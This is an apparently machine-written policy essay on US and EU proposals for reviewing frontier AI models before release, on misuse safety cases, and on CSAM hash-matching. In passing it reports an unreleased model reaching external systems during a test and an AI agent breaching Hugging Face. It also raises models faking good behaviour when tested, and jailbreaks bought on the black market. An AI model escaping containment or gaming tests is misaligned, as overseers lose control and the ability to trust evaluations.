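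The complete case combines the risk estimate with claims about the testers, the model and the company. The right-hand column of the table lists some ways a critic might try to defeat these claims.

| Claim | Evidence in the case | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The model adds serious risk only by helping novices along one known route | Experts' reading of capability tests | A second route, or a group with more money and skill |
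| The test requests represent real ones | Experts' judgement | A useful request that the experts did not think of |
| The testers are at least as good as novice attackers | Hiring for skill, bonuses for success, no shares in the company | A better attacker who publishes a method |
| The model behaves in tests as it will after release | Reasons to think that it has no motive or ability to fake good behaviour | Signs that the model recognises tests |
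| The developer will correct rising risk within a month | A written policy | A flaw that takes longer to find or fix |
| The safeguards will stay in place | Company commitments, and a judgement that no outsider is likely to remove them | Theft of the weights, or commercial pressure inside the company |

The $30,000 budget should also be questioned. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for two leading models below $14,000, but that leaves open whether someone with twice as much money would find one. The imaginary developer would buy jailbreaks on the black market at prices a novice could afford, but a seller can also sell the same method to someone else.

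Clymer and colleagues call their uplift model a toy with highly uncertain parameters. Its estimate is proportional to both the number of attempts and the damage from each success, so if experts are wrong by a factor of ten about both, the estimate may be wrong by a factor of 100. A developer can choose pessimistic values throughout, but it may then restrict a safe AI model. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents the argument from safeguards as one of several options. A developer might instead argue that a model's abilities pose no unacceptable risk even without safeguards, or that society has strengthened its defences, for example by repairing software in critical infrastructure before attackers can exploit it.

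### Bias and confidence in the argument

Critics of safety cases worry about confirmation bias. The people who write a case usually work for the company that wants to release the model. They start from the conclusion that it is safe and look for supporting evidence, so even honest writers may overlook evidence against it. Clymer and colleagues guard against this bias among the testers, who hold no shares in the company and earn more when they break the safeguards. The same rules should apply to the experts whose judgements support the rest of the case. A company could also pay a separate team to write the best argument that the model is dangerous.

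Another criticism is that a safety case can give a precise estimate of risk without stating how likely the argument itself is to be wrong. The misuse case relies on experts' judgement at seven points and does not estimate how likely each one is to be right. If each judgement independently had a 95 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all seven were right would be about 70 per cent.

The effect on the estimate can be large. Suppose that in the invented example there is a 30 per cent chance of an error so serious that the safeguards achieve nothing. The expected number of added successes is then

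0.7 × 0.005 + 0.3 × 0.073 ≈ 0.025 a year,

about five times the original figure. Most errors would do less damage than that, so this is close to a worst case. But even if the safeguards were otherwise perfect, a developer that had to show an annual risk below 1 in 100,000 would need the chance of such an error to be below about 1 in 7,000. No panel of experts can credibly claim that much confidence in its judgement of how terrorists will behave. A law that requires safety cases should therefore set a limit that the available evidence could actually support, and require the developer to include the chance of its own error in the estimate.

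A safety case written for release also comes too late to prevent harm during development. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI tightened network access and permissions across its research systems after an unreleased model had reached external systems during an internal cybersecurity test. OpenAI also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful actions, while it strengthened its safeguards. Developers could write a safety case before such a run, but they could not test the finished model. Refusals and account bans would be irrelevant because the model would have no public users. Developers would have to base the argument on results from earlier models and on evidence that the computers running the training can contain the resulting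 model.

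## Deciding whether a model may be released

Once a developer has written a safety case, somebody has to decide whether it is good enough. Under SB 1047 the developer would have made that decision itself, and California could have challenged it only by going to court. If a legislature wants someone other than the developer to decide, it has to choose who that is, what they must find before stopping a release, how long they can take and who can overrule them.

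### How the rules change the outcome

The legal standard can matter as much as the test results. In the earlier invented example of a safety case, a model with safeguards added an expected 0.005 successful attacks and 50 deaths a year. If the law allowed at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of an added attack each year, a reviewer would have to refuse the model. If the law required only that benefits outweigh risks, the reviewer could approve it after finding that it would save more than 50 lives a year, perhaps by speeding up medical research. If the law allowed refusal only for imminent danger, the model would almost certainly go on sale, because one extra attack every 200 years would be unlikely to count as imminent.

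When the evidence is unclear, the decision depends on who carries the burden of proof. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, for example, neither established nor ruled out that AI doubles a novice's chance of success. On that evidence, the models would be kept off the market if the developer had to prove them safe, but would stay on it if the government had to prove them unsafe.

A government agency has a clear advantage as a reviewer because it has access to classified information about weapons, but it has to compete with AI companies for a small number of specialists. Private evaluators can pay more, but they usually depend on the developer for their fees. Most American proposals therefore have private evaluators examine the developer and let a government department or a judge decide whether to stop a model.

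The law also has to settle what happens if the reviewer misses a deadline. An understaffed agency would approve models that nobody had examined if its silence counted as approval, but treating silence as refusal would let an official block a model indefinitely without giving a reason that a court could review. Under American drug law, a company may begin testing a new drug on people 30 days after it files its plans, unless the Food and Drug Administration objects, but it cannot sell the drug until the agency approves it. A legislature could similarly let a developer begin a limited release to verified customers if the reviewer misses the deadline, because the developer can reverse that release, but require a signed approval before anyone publishes the weights.

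*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), proposes combining minimum safety standards with an emergency power. A regulator would set the standards, which could be raised but never lowered. If a threat arose that the standards didn't adequately address, the government could use the emergency power to act immediately, and a court would promptly review its actions. Companies would have a rule to plan around in ordinary times. The emergency power would matter most when the standards were out of date, which may be often in a field that changes every few months.

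### What the US government did in 2026

The Trump administration began the year opposed to regulating frontier models. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, dates its shift in position to April, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model and the model's unprecedented cybersecurity abilities. Until then, officials had dismissed AI's national security risks for months, and their work on AI safety had mainly been trying to override state laws. In May they discussed having the federal government vet models before release, but the June executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, kept review voluntary.

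The government also used compulsion that month. On 12 June, Anthropic halted access to its Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 models because of restrictions under US export controls. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, the government lifted the restrictions on 30 June and Anthropic restored access the next day, 19 days after halting it.

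Export controls are a poor substitute for a release decision. Congress designed them to keep goods, software and technical knowledge from foreign countries and people. The main export control statute exempts decisions made under it from the usual requirements for public notice and comment, and from most judicial review. No statute on frontier AI set out what danger the government had to find before it stopped the two models, or what Anthropic had to show to get them back. The episode showed that the government can take a frontier model out of use within days, so advocates of a release law need only argue for attaching conditions to a power the government has already used.

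In August the administration produced a framework for reviewing models but did not publish its details, so outsiders cannot tell what a model must do to pass or what happens if it fails. There is some justification for keeping the test questions secret, because publishing questions about weapons would help both attackers and developers who wanted to cheat. A government can still publish the standard, the deadline and the consequences of failure, as China does with its pass marks.

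By late November, federal safeguards were still largely voluntary. Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* includes among them a framework for government cybersecurity evaluations and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, an agreement between the president and leading AI companies. Voluntary arrangements don't bind the government, which could still block a model with an export order even if the company had cooperated with every test. A company could also refuse every test and release its model anyway.

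### What the European Union requires

*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington research centre CSIS, notes that in 2023 OpenAI openly advocated licensing powerful models, while the European Union hurried to extend its AI Act to generative systems. The United States has still not passed a licensing law. The EU's rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but they do not require a licence either.

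The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in SB 1047. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold or of learning that the model will reach it. The developer must also evaluate the model, including by attacking it as a hostile user would, assess and reduce the systemic risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. A developer that has met these duties can release the model without waiting for the Commission's consent.

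Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the duties. It can demand documents and test a model itself. It can also require a developer to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. A company that disobeys faces a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The burden is divided between the developer and the Commission. The developer must gather evidence and act on it, and it breaks the law if it doesn't, even if its model turns out to be harmless. But the Commission must take the initiative to keep a model off the market. It can order measures against a systemic risk on the basis of its own evaluation only if that evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". This arrangement suits a model that runs on the company's own machines, because the company can withdraw it quickly. It is much weaker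 for an open-weight model, because thousands of people may have downloaded the weights before the Commission finishes its evaluation.

### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed proposal in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced on 23 July 2026. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) traces it to a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, which its drafters split up because a single bill might have had to go through as many as eight House committees. Bullock called that draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but thought its sweeping override of state laws would make it do more harm than good.

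The duties increase with the size of the company, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. Every developer of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations would publish a report on each new model, including its risk assessments. A large developer, with at least $1 billion of AI spending and more than $50 million of revenue over three years, would also write and follow a safety framework and be audited every year. A very large developer, with at least $10 billion of spending and more than $5 billion of revenue, would have to hire an independent verification organisation, a private evaluator licensed by the Commerce Department, to assess its safety continuously.

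The revenue test leaves out some well-funded companies. A laboratory that had spent $5 billion on AI but earned only $40 million would not count as large, so it would need neither a framework nor an audit. It would still have to publish reports, and the government could still stop its models.

The evaluator would judge whether the developer had reduced a model's catastrophic risk enough for the anticipated benefits to outweigh it. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must involve help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, certain crimes or cyberattacks by a model acting without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes control. The evaluator has a reason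 to be strict, because it could lose its licence if models it had verified turned out not to meet the standard. It could keep the licence by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended adequate corrections that the developer ignored.

Weighing benefits against risks comes closest to a safety standard for release, but it is not a strict one. There is no agreed way to add up the benefits of a general-purpose model, and a developer will naturally expect them to be large. The people who benefit may also differ from the people at risk. Trahan's summary describes a duty to be assessed but mentions no duty to withhold a model until the evaluator is satisfied.

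To stop a model, the Secretary of Commerce would have to make a separate finding that it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". An evaluator that reached the same conclusion would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would need only a preliminary determination and would expire after 45 days, while a final order would need a written finding and would expire after 90. The Secretary could renew a final order only by making a new finding, so keeping a permanently dangerous model off the market would take about four findings a year.

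A developer could ask for a quick administrative hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and then go to the federal courts in Washington, D.C. Ignoring an order would cost up to $10 million a day for each violation, or $450 million over the life of a provisional order. Wilfully ignoring an order would be a crime.

Much would depend on how judges read "imminent". The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one. Read literally, this means the risk must be present or impending, but the disaster itself may be years away. A model already on sale that could help someone make a weapon would then count as an imminent risk even if nobody was planning an attack. A judge who gave "imminent" its ordinary meaning would demand evidence that harm was near, which the government would rarely have before a release.

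The bill lets the Commerce Department raise the threshold of 10^26 operations but not lower it, another weakness that should have been foreseen after Newsom's veto of SB 1047. A dangerous model trained more efficiently could therefore fall outside both the Act and the Secretary's emergency power.

### The Senate draft and Anthropic's bill

Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have negotiated a different approach. Their proposal, described in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), would legally require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and developers could challenge the decision in federal court. In September the negotiators were still arguing about how much power the government should have and who should run the tests. *US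 Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026) adds that the Commerce Secretary might be able to request proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm.

That would put some of the burden on the developer, but showing that it took reasonable steps would not prove that the model is safe. The reasonable care standard in SB 1047 was the same compromise. Developers can at least supply this kind of proof.

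Anthropic has circulated a bill of its own, after publishing a framework in June (Anthropic, 2026). Under the framework, developers would test their models for catastrophic risks, show how they had reduced them, and answer to a government agency with the authority to act on the results. According to a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the framework applies only to developers of very large models with either annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion. It would therefore cover a laboratory with large spending and small revenue, which the FRONTIER Act treats lightly.

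The blocking power in Anthropic's bill is narrower than the one in the FRONTIER Act. The government could block a model only for a foreseeable, near-term risk of causing more than $1 billion of damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. The power apparently wouldn't cover a model that helped people make nerve gas or a nuclear device. Only the Commerce Department could act, and it would first have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, D.C. Baker Botts points out that no reported incident has yet caused damage on that scale, but the government could act before such harm occurred.

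CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that Charlie Bullock, writing on X, called the proposal "pretty reasonable" and said it went further than other leading developers had gone but was weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Requiring a judge's order need not cause much delay, since federal judges can issue a temporary restraining order within hours. The larger difference is that the FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary act on a preliminary determination and defend it afterwards, whereas under Anthropic's bill the model stays available until the government has convinced a judge.

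The company's position has also moved. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* favours a power to block or deter the release of models that pose "a significant risk of catastrophic harm". The draft bill required the risk to be near-term. On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out principles for legislation that come much closer to a licensing system. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that government agencies or evaluators they license would have to test every frontier model. The government could block a release, or stop training and use inside the company, if the risk to the public was "unacceptable". A defined administrative process would guard against arbitrary decisions. "Unacceptable" is a lower bar than "imminent", and Amodei's principles do not require a judge's order to block a model.

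### Other proposals and their prospects

On 19 November Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act. The act would require safety frameworks and incident reports, and give the government emergency authority to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Rep. Sara Jacobs's office. Maloy, a Utah Republican, wants companies to be able to show that they have "done their homework" before their systems go into wide use. The power to stop a model would apply only in an emergency, although her wording seems to place a burden on the developer. The sponsors were still asking experts for advice on the text.

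OpenAI's June blueprint for a federal framework calls for gates before deployment, and includes evaluations for severe risks, third-party audits and a "procurement gate" (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026). A procurement gate controls what the government buys, so on its own it would not keep a dangerous model from the public. The institute's main criticism is that these requirements rely on evaluation methods that do not exist yet. Every proposal that depends on testing has this problem. S. 2938, a 2025 U.S. Senate bill, deals with it by starting with a federal testing programme and using the results to recommend certification and licensing rules to Congress.

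Of the current proposals, only Representative Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter Act contains a full proof-of-safety requirement. High-risk systems would have to be shown safe in isolated government testing facilities and win federal approval before release. The act would also require every AI company to hold a public charter, renewed every ten years (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies*, 2026). Congress would approve the charters of companies worth $1 billion or more. Because the act combines the safety test with rules on company ownership, union recognition and the make-up of boards, a legislator who wanted only the test would have to separate it from the other provisions.

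The table compares the proposals as they stood on 1 December 2026.

| Proposal | What allows the government to stop a model | Who has to prove what | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (July version) | A finding of imminent catastrophic risk by the Commerce Secretary | The Secretary must justify the order | In a House committee; Trahan is revising it |
| Senate draft | A judgement that the model is unsafe; the extent of the power was undecided in September | The developer may have to show reasonable precautions | No text published by mid-September |
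| Anthropic's draft bill | A judge's order, for a near-term risk above $1 billion or 50 people killed or seriously injured | The Commerce Department must persuade the judge | Private draft |
| Amodei's November principles | An unacceptable risk to the public | The developer assesses risk and submits to testing; the burden in a dispute is unspecified | Essay |
| SAFE AI Act | A serious and immediate danger | The government would apparently have to show the danger | Outline |
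| National AI Charter Act | No finding needed, because release requires approval | The developer must demonstrate safety | Framework, not introduced |

In November the Democrats won both houses of Congress, and from January they will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Bills that have not passed by then lapse, and their sponsors must reintroduce them. Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not accepted the changes. Her new version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, and would add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build their successors.

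President Trump can veto any bill Congress passes. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of the votes in each house, which is 290 in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes, so the Democrats would need at least 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, sees the veto threat as a chance to pass light-touch rules that address the main concerns. Whichever policy is better, a bill that requires the government to prove danger is more likely to survive the veto threat than one that requires developers to prove safety.

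### Prior restraint on speech

A prior restraint is an official order that stops people from publishing something, rather than a penalty for having published it. American courts are deeply suspicious of such orders. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court considered a law that required cinemas to submit films to a censorship board. The court held that the censor must bear the burden of proof, that any restraint before a court ruling must be brief, and that a judge must decide promptly.

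Those conditions pose a problem for a law that keeps a model off the market until its developer proves it harmless. If releasing a model counts as speech, the burden of proof should fall on the government. The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's bill fit the conditions much better, since the government has to justify its order and a court can review it.

Courts have not settled whether a model is speech. In 1999 a federal appeals court panel held that export controls on encryption source code were an unconstitutional prior restraint, because programmers use code to express ideas to one another. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government changed its rules before the court ruled again. The argument is weaker for model weights, because nobody can read billions of numbers the way people read source code. A hosted chatbot looks more like a service than a publication,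 and governments license many services. However, users have a right to receive the chatbot's answers, and a judge might see an order to withdraw the chatbot as an order against those answers.

Even speech can be restricted when it concerns weapons. In 1979 a federal judge temporarily barred the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper published similar information. The case gives some support to a narrow rule on weapons advice, but very little to a rule that a model must not help anyone break any law. It also illustrates that a restraint stops working once someone else publishes the same information.

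### Political misuse

A government that can block models can use that power against companies it dislikes. The Trump administration banned Anthropic from the Pentagon four months before export controls took the company's models out of use. The timing does not show that the controls were a punishment, and there were serious reasons to worry about models with strong cyber abilities. But the company had little chance to test the government's reasons in court.

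The reply is that a good statute makes misuse harder than it is now. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary would have to give written reasons for an order, state what the developer must do to have it lifted, report to Congress and defend the decision before a judge. The Act would also be the only way for federal officials to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. An official could still avoid that limit by citing another reason, such as keeping technology from a foreign country. Anthropic's bill leaves less room for this because it would bar every other department, agency and officer from suspending a model's development, release or internal use.

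Favouritism is harder to prevent than persecution, because none of those safeguards helps if the Secretary decides to leave a friendly company's dangerous model alone. Lau and colleagues report that House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's family influenced his decisions about a suspected chip-smuggling case. A department spokesman says the department handled the case properly. Whatever the inquiry finds, the FRONTIER Act would give the Commerce Secretary the power to block releases. Requiring approval before any release would make this kind of neglect harder, because an official would have to sign a document saying that the model was safe. A less burdensome remedy would be to let the independent evaluator go to court if the Secretary ignored its warning.

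### Capture by large firms

Critics also suspect that the largest developers want rules that only they can afford. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes Amodei as asking the government to impose the regulations he proposed on all frontier AI companies, and reports that others have received his ideas coldly. The News International notes that Anthropic would be subject to the bill it drafted, and that the thresholds of $1 billion and 50 people are high.

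Trump has made almost the opposite complaint. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* quotes him asking when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". Both complaints can be partly right. A company may sincerely want regulation and still write it to suit its own products, so it is more useful to ask what each clause would do.

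On that test, the size thresholds remove most of the worry about small firms, since the FRONTIER Act's audits apply only to companies that spend at least $1 billion. Developers' influence over the evaluations is a more serious problem, because the methods do not exist yet and the people who write them will probably come from the developers or use their research. Anthropic's bill would let developers pay their evaluators as long as the fee does not depend on the result, but an evaluator that wants to be hired again would still have a reason to be lenient. The government could remove that reason by collecting the fees and assigning the evaluators. The FRONTIER Act lets developers choose their evaluators, but requires Congress's audit office to report annually on how independent the evaluators are.

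### Delay

Opponents of pre-release review say that it would slow American companies down and let Chinese ones catch up. How much it would slow them depends on whether they can work on the next model during the review. Suppose that they can, and that a company finishes a new model every four months and each one waits 45 days for review. Customers would receive every model 45 days late, but they would still receive one every four months. The gap between American and Chinese models would narrow by 45 days only once.

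A queue delays a release much more than the statutory review period does. If companies submit ten models a year and the agency can review six, the backlog grows by four a year, and after three years a new model would wait two years behind twelve others. A legislature worried about delay should therefore focus more on the agency's budget than on the number of days in the statute. It could also let reviewers start during training, so that most of the review is done by the time the model is finished.

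Leading companies can evidently tolerate some waiting. Stanton reports that Anthropic waits 14 days after training a model before using it for research on future models, and that it postponed training its next model from November to January to improve its security and its control over the model's behaviour. However, a leading company can tolerate delays more easily than one trying to catch up, and companies can plan more easily for a delay they choose than for one a regulator imposes. On China, Amodei would combine domestic regulation with tighter controls on chips and on remote access to data centres. How well this works would depend on how effective those controls are.

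### Developers who publish their weights

An approval rule is hardest on open-weight developers because they cannot cite classifiers, account bans or later fixes as safeguards, as a company that hosts its model can. A regulator could therefore approve a hosted model and reject an equally capable open-weight one. This would also hurt researchers and small businesses that depend on free models.

That difference follows from the danger, because emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act can restrict a hosted model at any time but cannot retrieve copies of a published one. The bill partly accounts for this by treating the publication of weights as a change that can call for a new risk assessment. A fairer rule might also depend on what the release adds, since withholding weights protects nobody if equally capable ones are already public.

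People who modify published models need clearer protection. The FRONTIER Act counts both the original training and any later fine-tuning toward its threshold. On one reading, a university that downloaded a model trained with more than 10^26 operations and trained it for a few more hours would become a frontier developer. It would then have to publish risk assessments and could face penalties of $1 million a day. SB 1047 avoided this by setting a separate threshold for fine-tuning, and Congress could do the same.

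### Danger before release

A release decision and the safety case written for it both come too late if the model does harm during development. In July 2026 an autonomous agent built on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the breach began in an internal evaluation involving a model that OpenAI had not released.

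Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach. The bill would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident. Defying an emergency order would cost up to $20 million a day. But the bill would probably not have covered the breach that prompted it, because it applies to systems that a company offers to others and excludes incidents during structured testing.

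The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to report catastrophic risks from models they use only internally, and would let the Secretary suspend that use. Amodei would also require a risk assessment whenever a company begins training a frontier model or starts using one internally, with outside evaluators who have roughly the same access as employees. An evaluator who sees a model only when it is ready for sale misses the months when a capable system ran with fewer safeguards than the public version. Companies may object that earlier assessment puts regulators inside their research, where most experiments fail and secrets are valuable.

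These rules apply to development that the government knows about. The FRONTIER Act relies on large developers to register themselves, and the Secretary cannot suspend a training run that nobody has reported.

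## How providers screen for child sexual abuse material

Compute screening could help officials find unreported training runs. Its proponents often cite the screening of users' files for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) as a precedent. CSAM screening depends on lists of millions of files that people have already identified as illegal, and nobody has such a list for AI training.

### From an upload to a police report

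Most CSAM screening uses hash matching. A hash is a short string of characters that software calculates from the data in a file. Copies of a file have the same hash, and two different files almost never do. When a Google employee confirms that an image is CSAM, the company stores the image's hash. Its software then compares the stored hashes with those of files that pass through its services.

The court opinion *United States v. William Miller* describes how Google's software found that a Gmail account had uploaded two files whose hashes matched those of known child sexual abuse material. Google sent the files and the IP address used to upload them to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit organisation that collects such reports for the United States. NCMEC traced the address to Kentucky, where a local detective connected the account to Miller.

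Companies differ in whether a person looks at a file before the company reports it. Google sometimes reports a match automatically, according to a U.S. District Court order (2019). Amazon has human reviewers verify matches on Amazon Photos, its photo storage service. Amazon Photos reported 21,437 images in 2025.

NCMEC's analysts then examine the files and label them with details such as the children's estimated ages. NCMEC's software recognises a labelled file if another company reports it later, so the analysts don't have to view it again. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* says analysts labelled 14.6 million files that year. They review an image or video at least three times before adding its hash to a list for technology companies. At the end of 2025 the list held 12.1 million hashes, and 78 companies used it.

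NCMEC sends each report to the police force best placed to act on it. That force is often abroad, since 77 per cent of the 2025 reports involved users outside the United States. NCMEC flagged more than 53,000 reports as urgent or as involving a child in imminent danger.

### Why matching finds copies and misses new images

The law firm Perkins Coie (2015) told a federal appeals court that hash matching was a reliable and accurate way to identify duplicates. This is true for exact duplicates, but with an ordinary hash, changing a single pixel produces a completely different string, so an offender could avoid detection by resizing a picture. Many services therefore use perceptual hashes, which record the pattern of light and dark in an image. An altered copy gets a hash close to the original's, and the software reports a match if the difference is small enough.

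Setting the permitted difference involves a trade-off. Suppose that each hash is a string of 64 ones and zeros, that the hashes of unrelated images are effectively random, and that the software accepts up to *t* differing digits. If a company scans *N* innocent images against a list of *L* hashes, the expected number of false matches is

*N* × *L* × [C(64, 0) + C(64, 1) + … + C(64, *t*)] / 2^64,

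where C(64, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* digits out of 64. For a billion images and a list of 12.1 million, this gives about 450 false matches if the software accepts four differing digits, 55,000 if it accepts six and 3.4 million if it accepts eight. Real systems use longer hashes, and real images are not random, but a slightly looser setting can still produce far more errors.

No setting will find an image unrelated to anything on the list. British border officers can scan a phone in about 15 seconds for files in a police database of known CSAM. The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a factsheet on the new law, acknowledges that the scan will miss images an offender has made that the police have not yet added to the database. Those images may be the most urgent, because the abuse may be continuing.

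Hash matching still detects a lot of material because offenders share the same files for years. Only 48 per cent of the images and 28 per cent of the videos that companies reported to NCMEC in 2025 were unique. Images of one child have appeared in reports more than 1.4 million times over 20 years.

To find material that nobody has reported before, companies use classifiers, which are AI models trained on labelled examples to estimate how likely an image is to be CSAM. Because classifiers rely on an image's appearance, they can flag innocent pictures by mistake. In 2021 Google's software flagged photographs that a father in San Francisco had taken of his young son's infection at a nurse's request. The police cleared him, but Google did not restore his account.

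### What the report totals measure

NCMEC received 21.3 million reports in 2025, containing 61.8 million images, videos and other files. Companies sent more than 99 per cent of the reports. Only about 300 companies reported anything, and five of them accounted for more than three quarters of the total.

NCMEC says reports connected with generative AI rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. Amazon submitted 1.1 million of the 2025 reports after scanning material it had gathered from the public web to train its AI models, so the increase is not a good measure of growth in AI-generated abuse. In 2024, Amazon and its subsidiaries made only 64,195 reports of any kind. Fallon McNulty, who runs NCMEC's reporting system, called the surge "an outlier" in The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training* (2026). She said Amazon had supplied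 almost no information about where the files came from, so the police could do little with them.

NCMEC's form contributed to the confusion. Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data* explains that the form has a single checkbox for "Generative AI", which companies tick for several different reasons. A company might tick it after finding old photographs in training data or after catching a user making new images. In January 2026, Stanford CIS researcher Riana Pfefferkorn wrote that all of Amazon's reports concerned matches with known CSAM of real victims, and none concerned AI-generated images.

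Amazon's staff reviewed the 1,098,047 reports from its training data and found that 99.6 per cent were false positives, which the company retracted. Only 4,376 were confirmed CSAM. As the calculation above shows, a matching system set to accept loose resemblances could produce errors on this scale. Amazon says it has since improved its detection.

NCMEC's total of 1.5 million reports still includes Amazon's. Without those, about 400,000 remain, and in more than 182,000 of them an offender possessed, made or tried to make AI-generated CSAM. Most were apparently attempts, since NCMEC counts only about 7,000 reports of users who generated or possessed it. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds and removes CSAM, provides better evidence of a real increase because its analysts assess the images themselves. They confirmed 6,310 illegal AI-generated images in the first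 half of 2026, compared with just over 4,500 in all of 2025, according to IBTimes UK's *UK Strikes Back Against AI Child Abuse With Tough New Rules* (2026).

Any law that punishes companies for failing to report but not for reporting too much will encourage this kind of over-reporting. A compute screening law would face the same problem, and its reports would be harder to verify because no analyst could check one by looking at an image.

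### A duty to report without a duty to search

Section 2258A of the US federal criminal code requires providers to report CSAM that they find, but explicitly does not require them to monitor their users or search for it. A provider must report as soon as reasonably possible after it gains "actual knowledge" of an apparent offence, according to the text reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Reporting requirements of providers*. A company with at least 100 million monthly users that knowingly and wilfully fails to report faces a fine of up to $850,000, or $1 million for a repeated failure, according to the text at CustomsMobile. The limits were $150,000 and $300,000 in the edition from GovInfo (2022).

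One reason for leaving the search voluntary is the Fourth Amendment, which protects people against unreasonable searches by the government. Police normally need a warrant to read someone's email, but a private company does not, because the amendment does not apply to it, and the police may use what the company finds. But if a private organization acts as the government's agent, its searches must meet the same constitutional standard as a police search.

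The leading case on this question began when AOL's software matched one of four images attached to an email from Walter Ackerman. AOL blocked the email, closed his account and forwarded everything to NCMEC, where an analyst opened the email and viewed all four images. The Tenth Circuit (2016) said it had to decide whether NCMEC counted as part of the government and whether NCMEC had merely repeated AOL's search.

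In *United States v. Ackerman*, Gorsuch (2016) ruled for Ackerman on both points. NCMEC is formally private, but Congress gave it special duties, including running the reporting system that AOL had to use. Techdirt's *Court Says Child Porn Clearinghouse Acts As A Government Entity* (2016) adds that the federal government supplied 75 per cent of its funding. The analyst had also gone further than AOL, whose staff never opened the email or looked at the images. According to Courthouse News, Gorsuch was confident that the police would "struggle not at all" to get a warrant in such cases. Ackerman's conviction stood because courts later decided that the investigators had acted in good faith.

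*Ackerman* concerned NCMEC's search rather than AOL's, but its reasoning suggests what would happen if Congress made scanning compulsory. AOL chose to scan its customers' email for its own reasons. If a statute had required the scan, Ackerman could have argued that AOL was searching on the government's behalf without a warrant. The Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in 1989, when it applied the Fourth Amendment to drug tests that federal rules required private railways to give their workers. It then upheld the tests as reasonable because of the danger to the public, so compulsory scanning could also be lawful. But if a court found the scanning unreasonable, it could exclude the evidence, and some offenders could escape conviction as a result.

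Courts disagree about how far the police can rely on a match. In *United States v. Maher*, an appeals court held that officers who looked at a matched image had gone beyond Google's search, because they learned more from viewing the image than from its hash. In Miller's case, a different appeals court allowed the police to look because a match made it virtually certain what they would see. A company can avoid the problem by having an employee view the file before reporting it.

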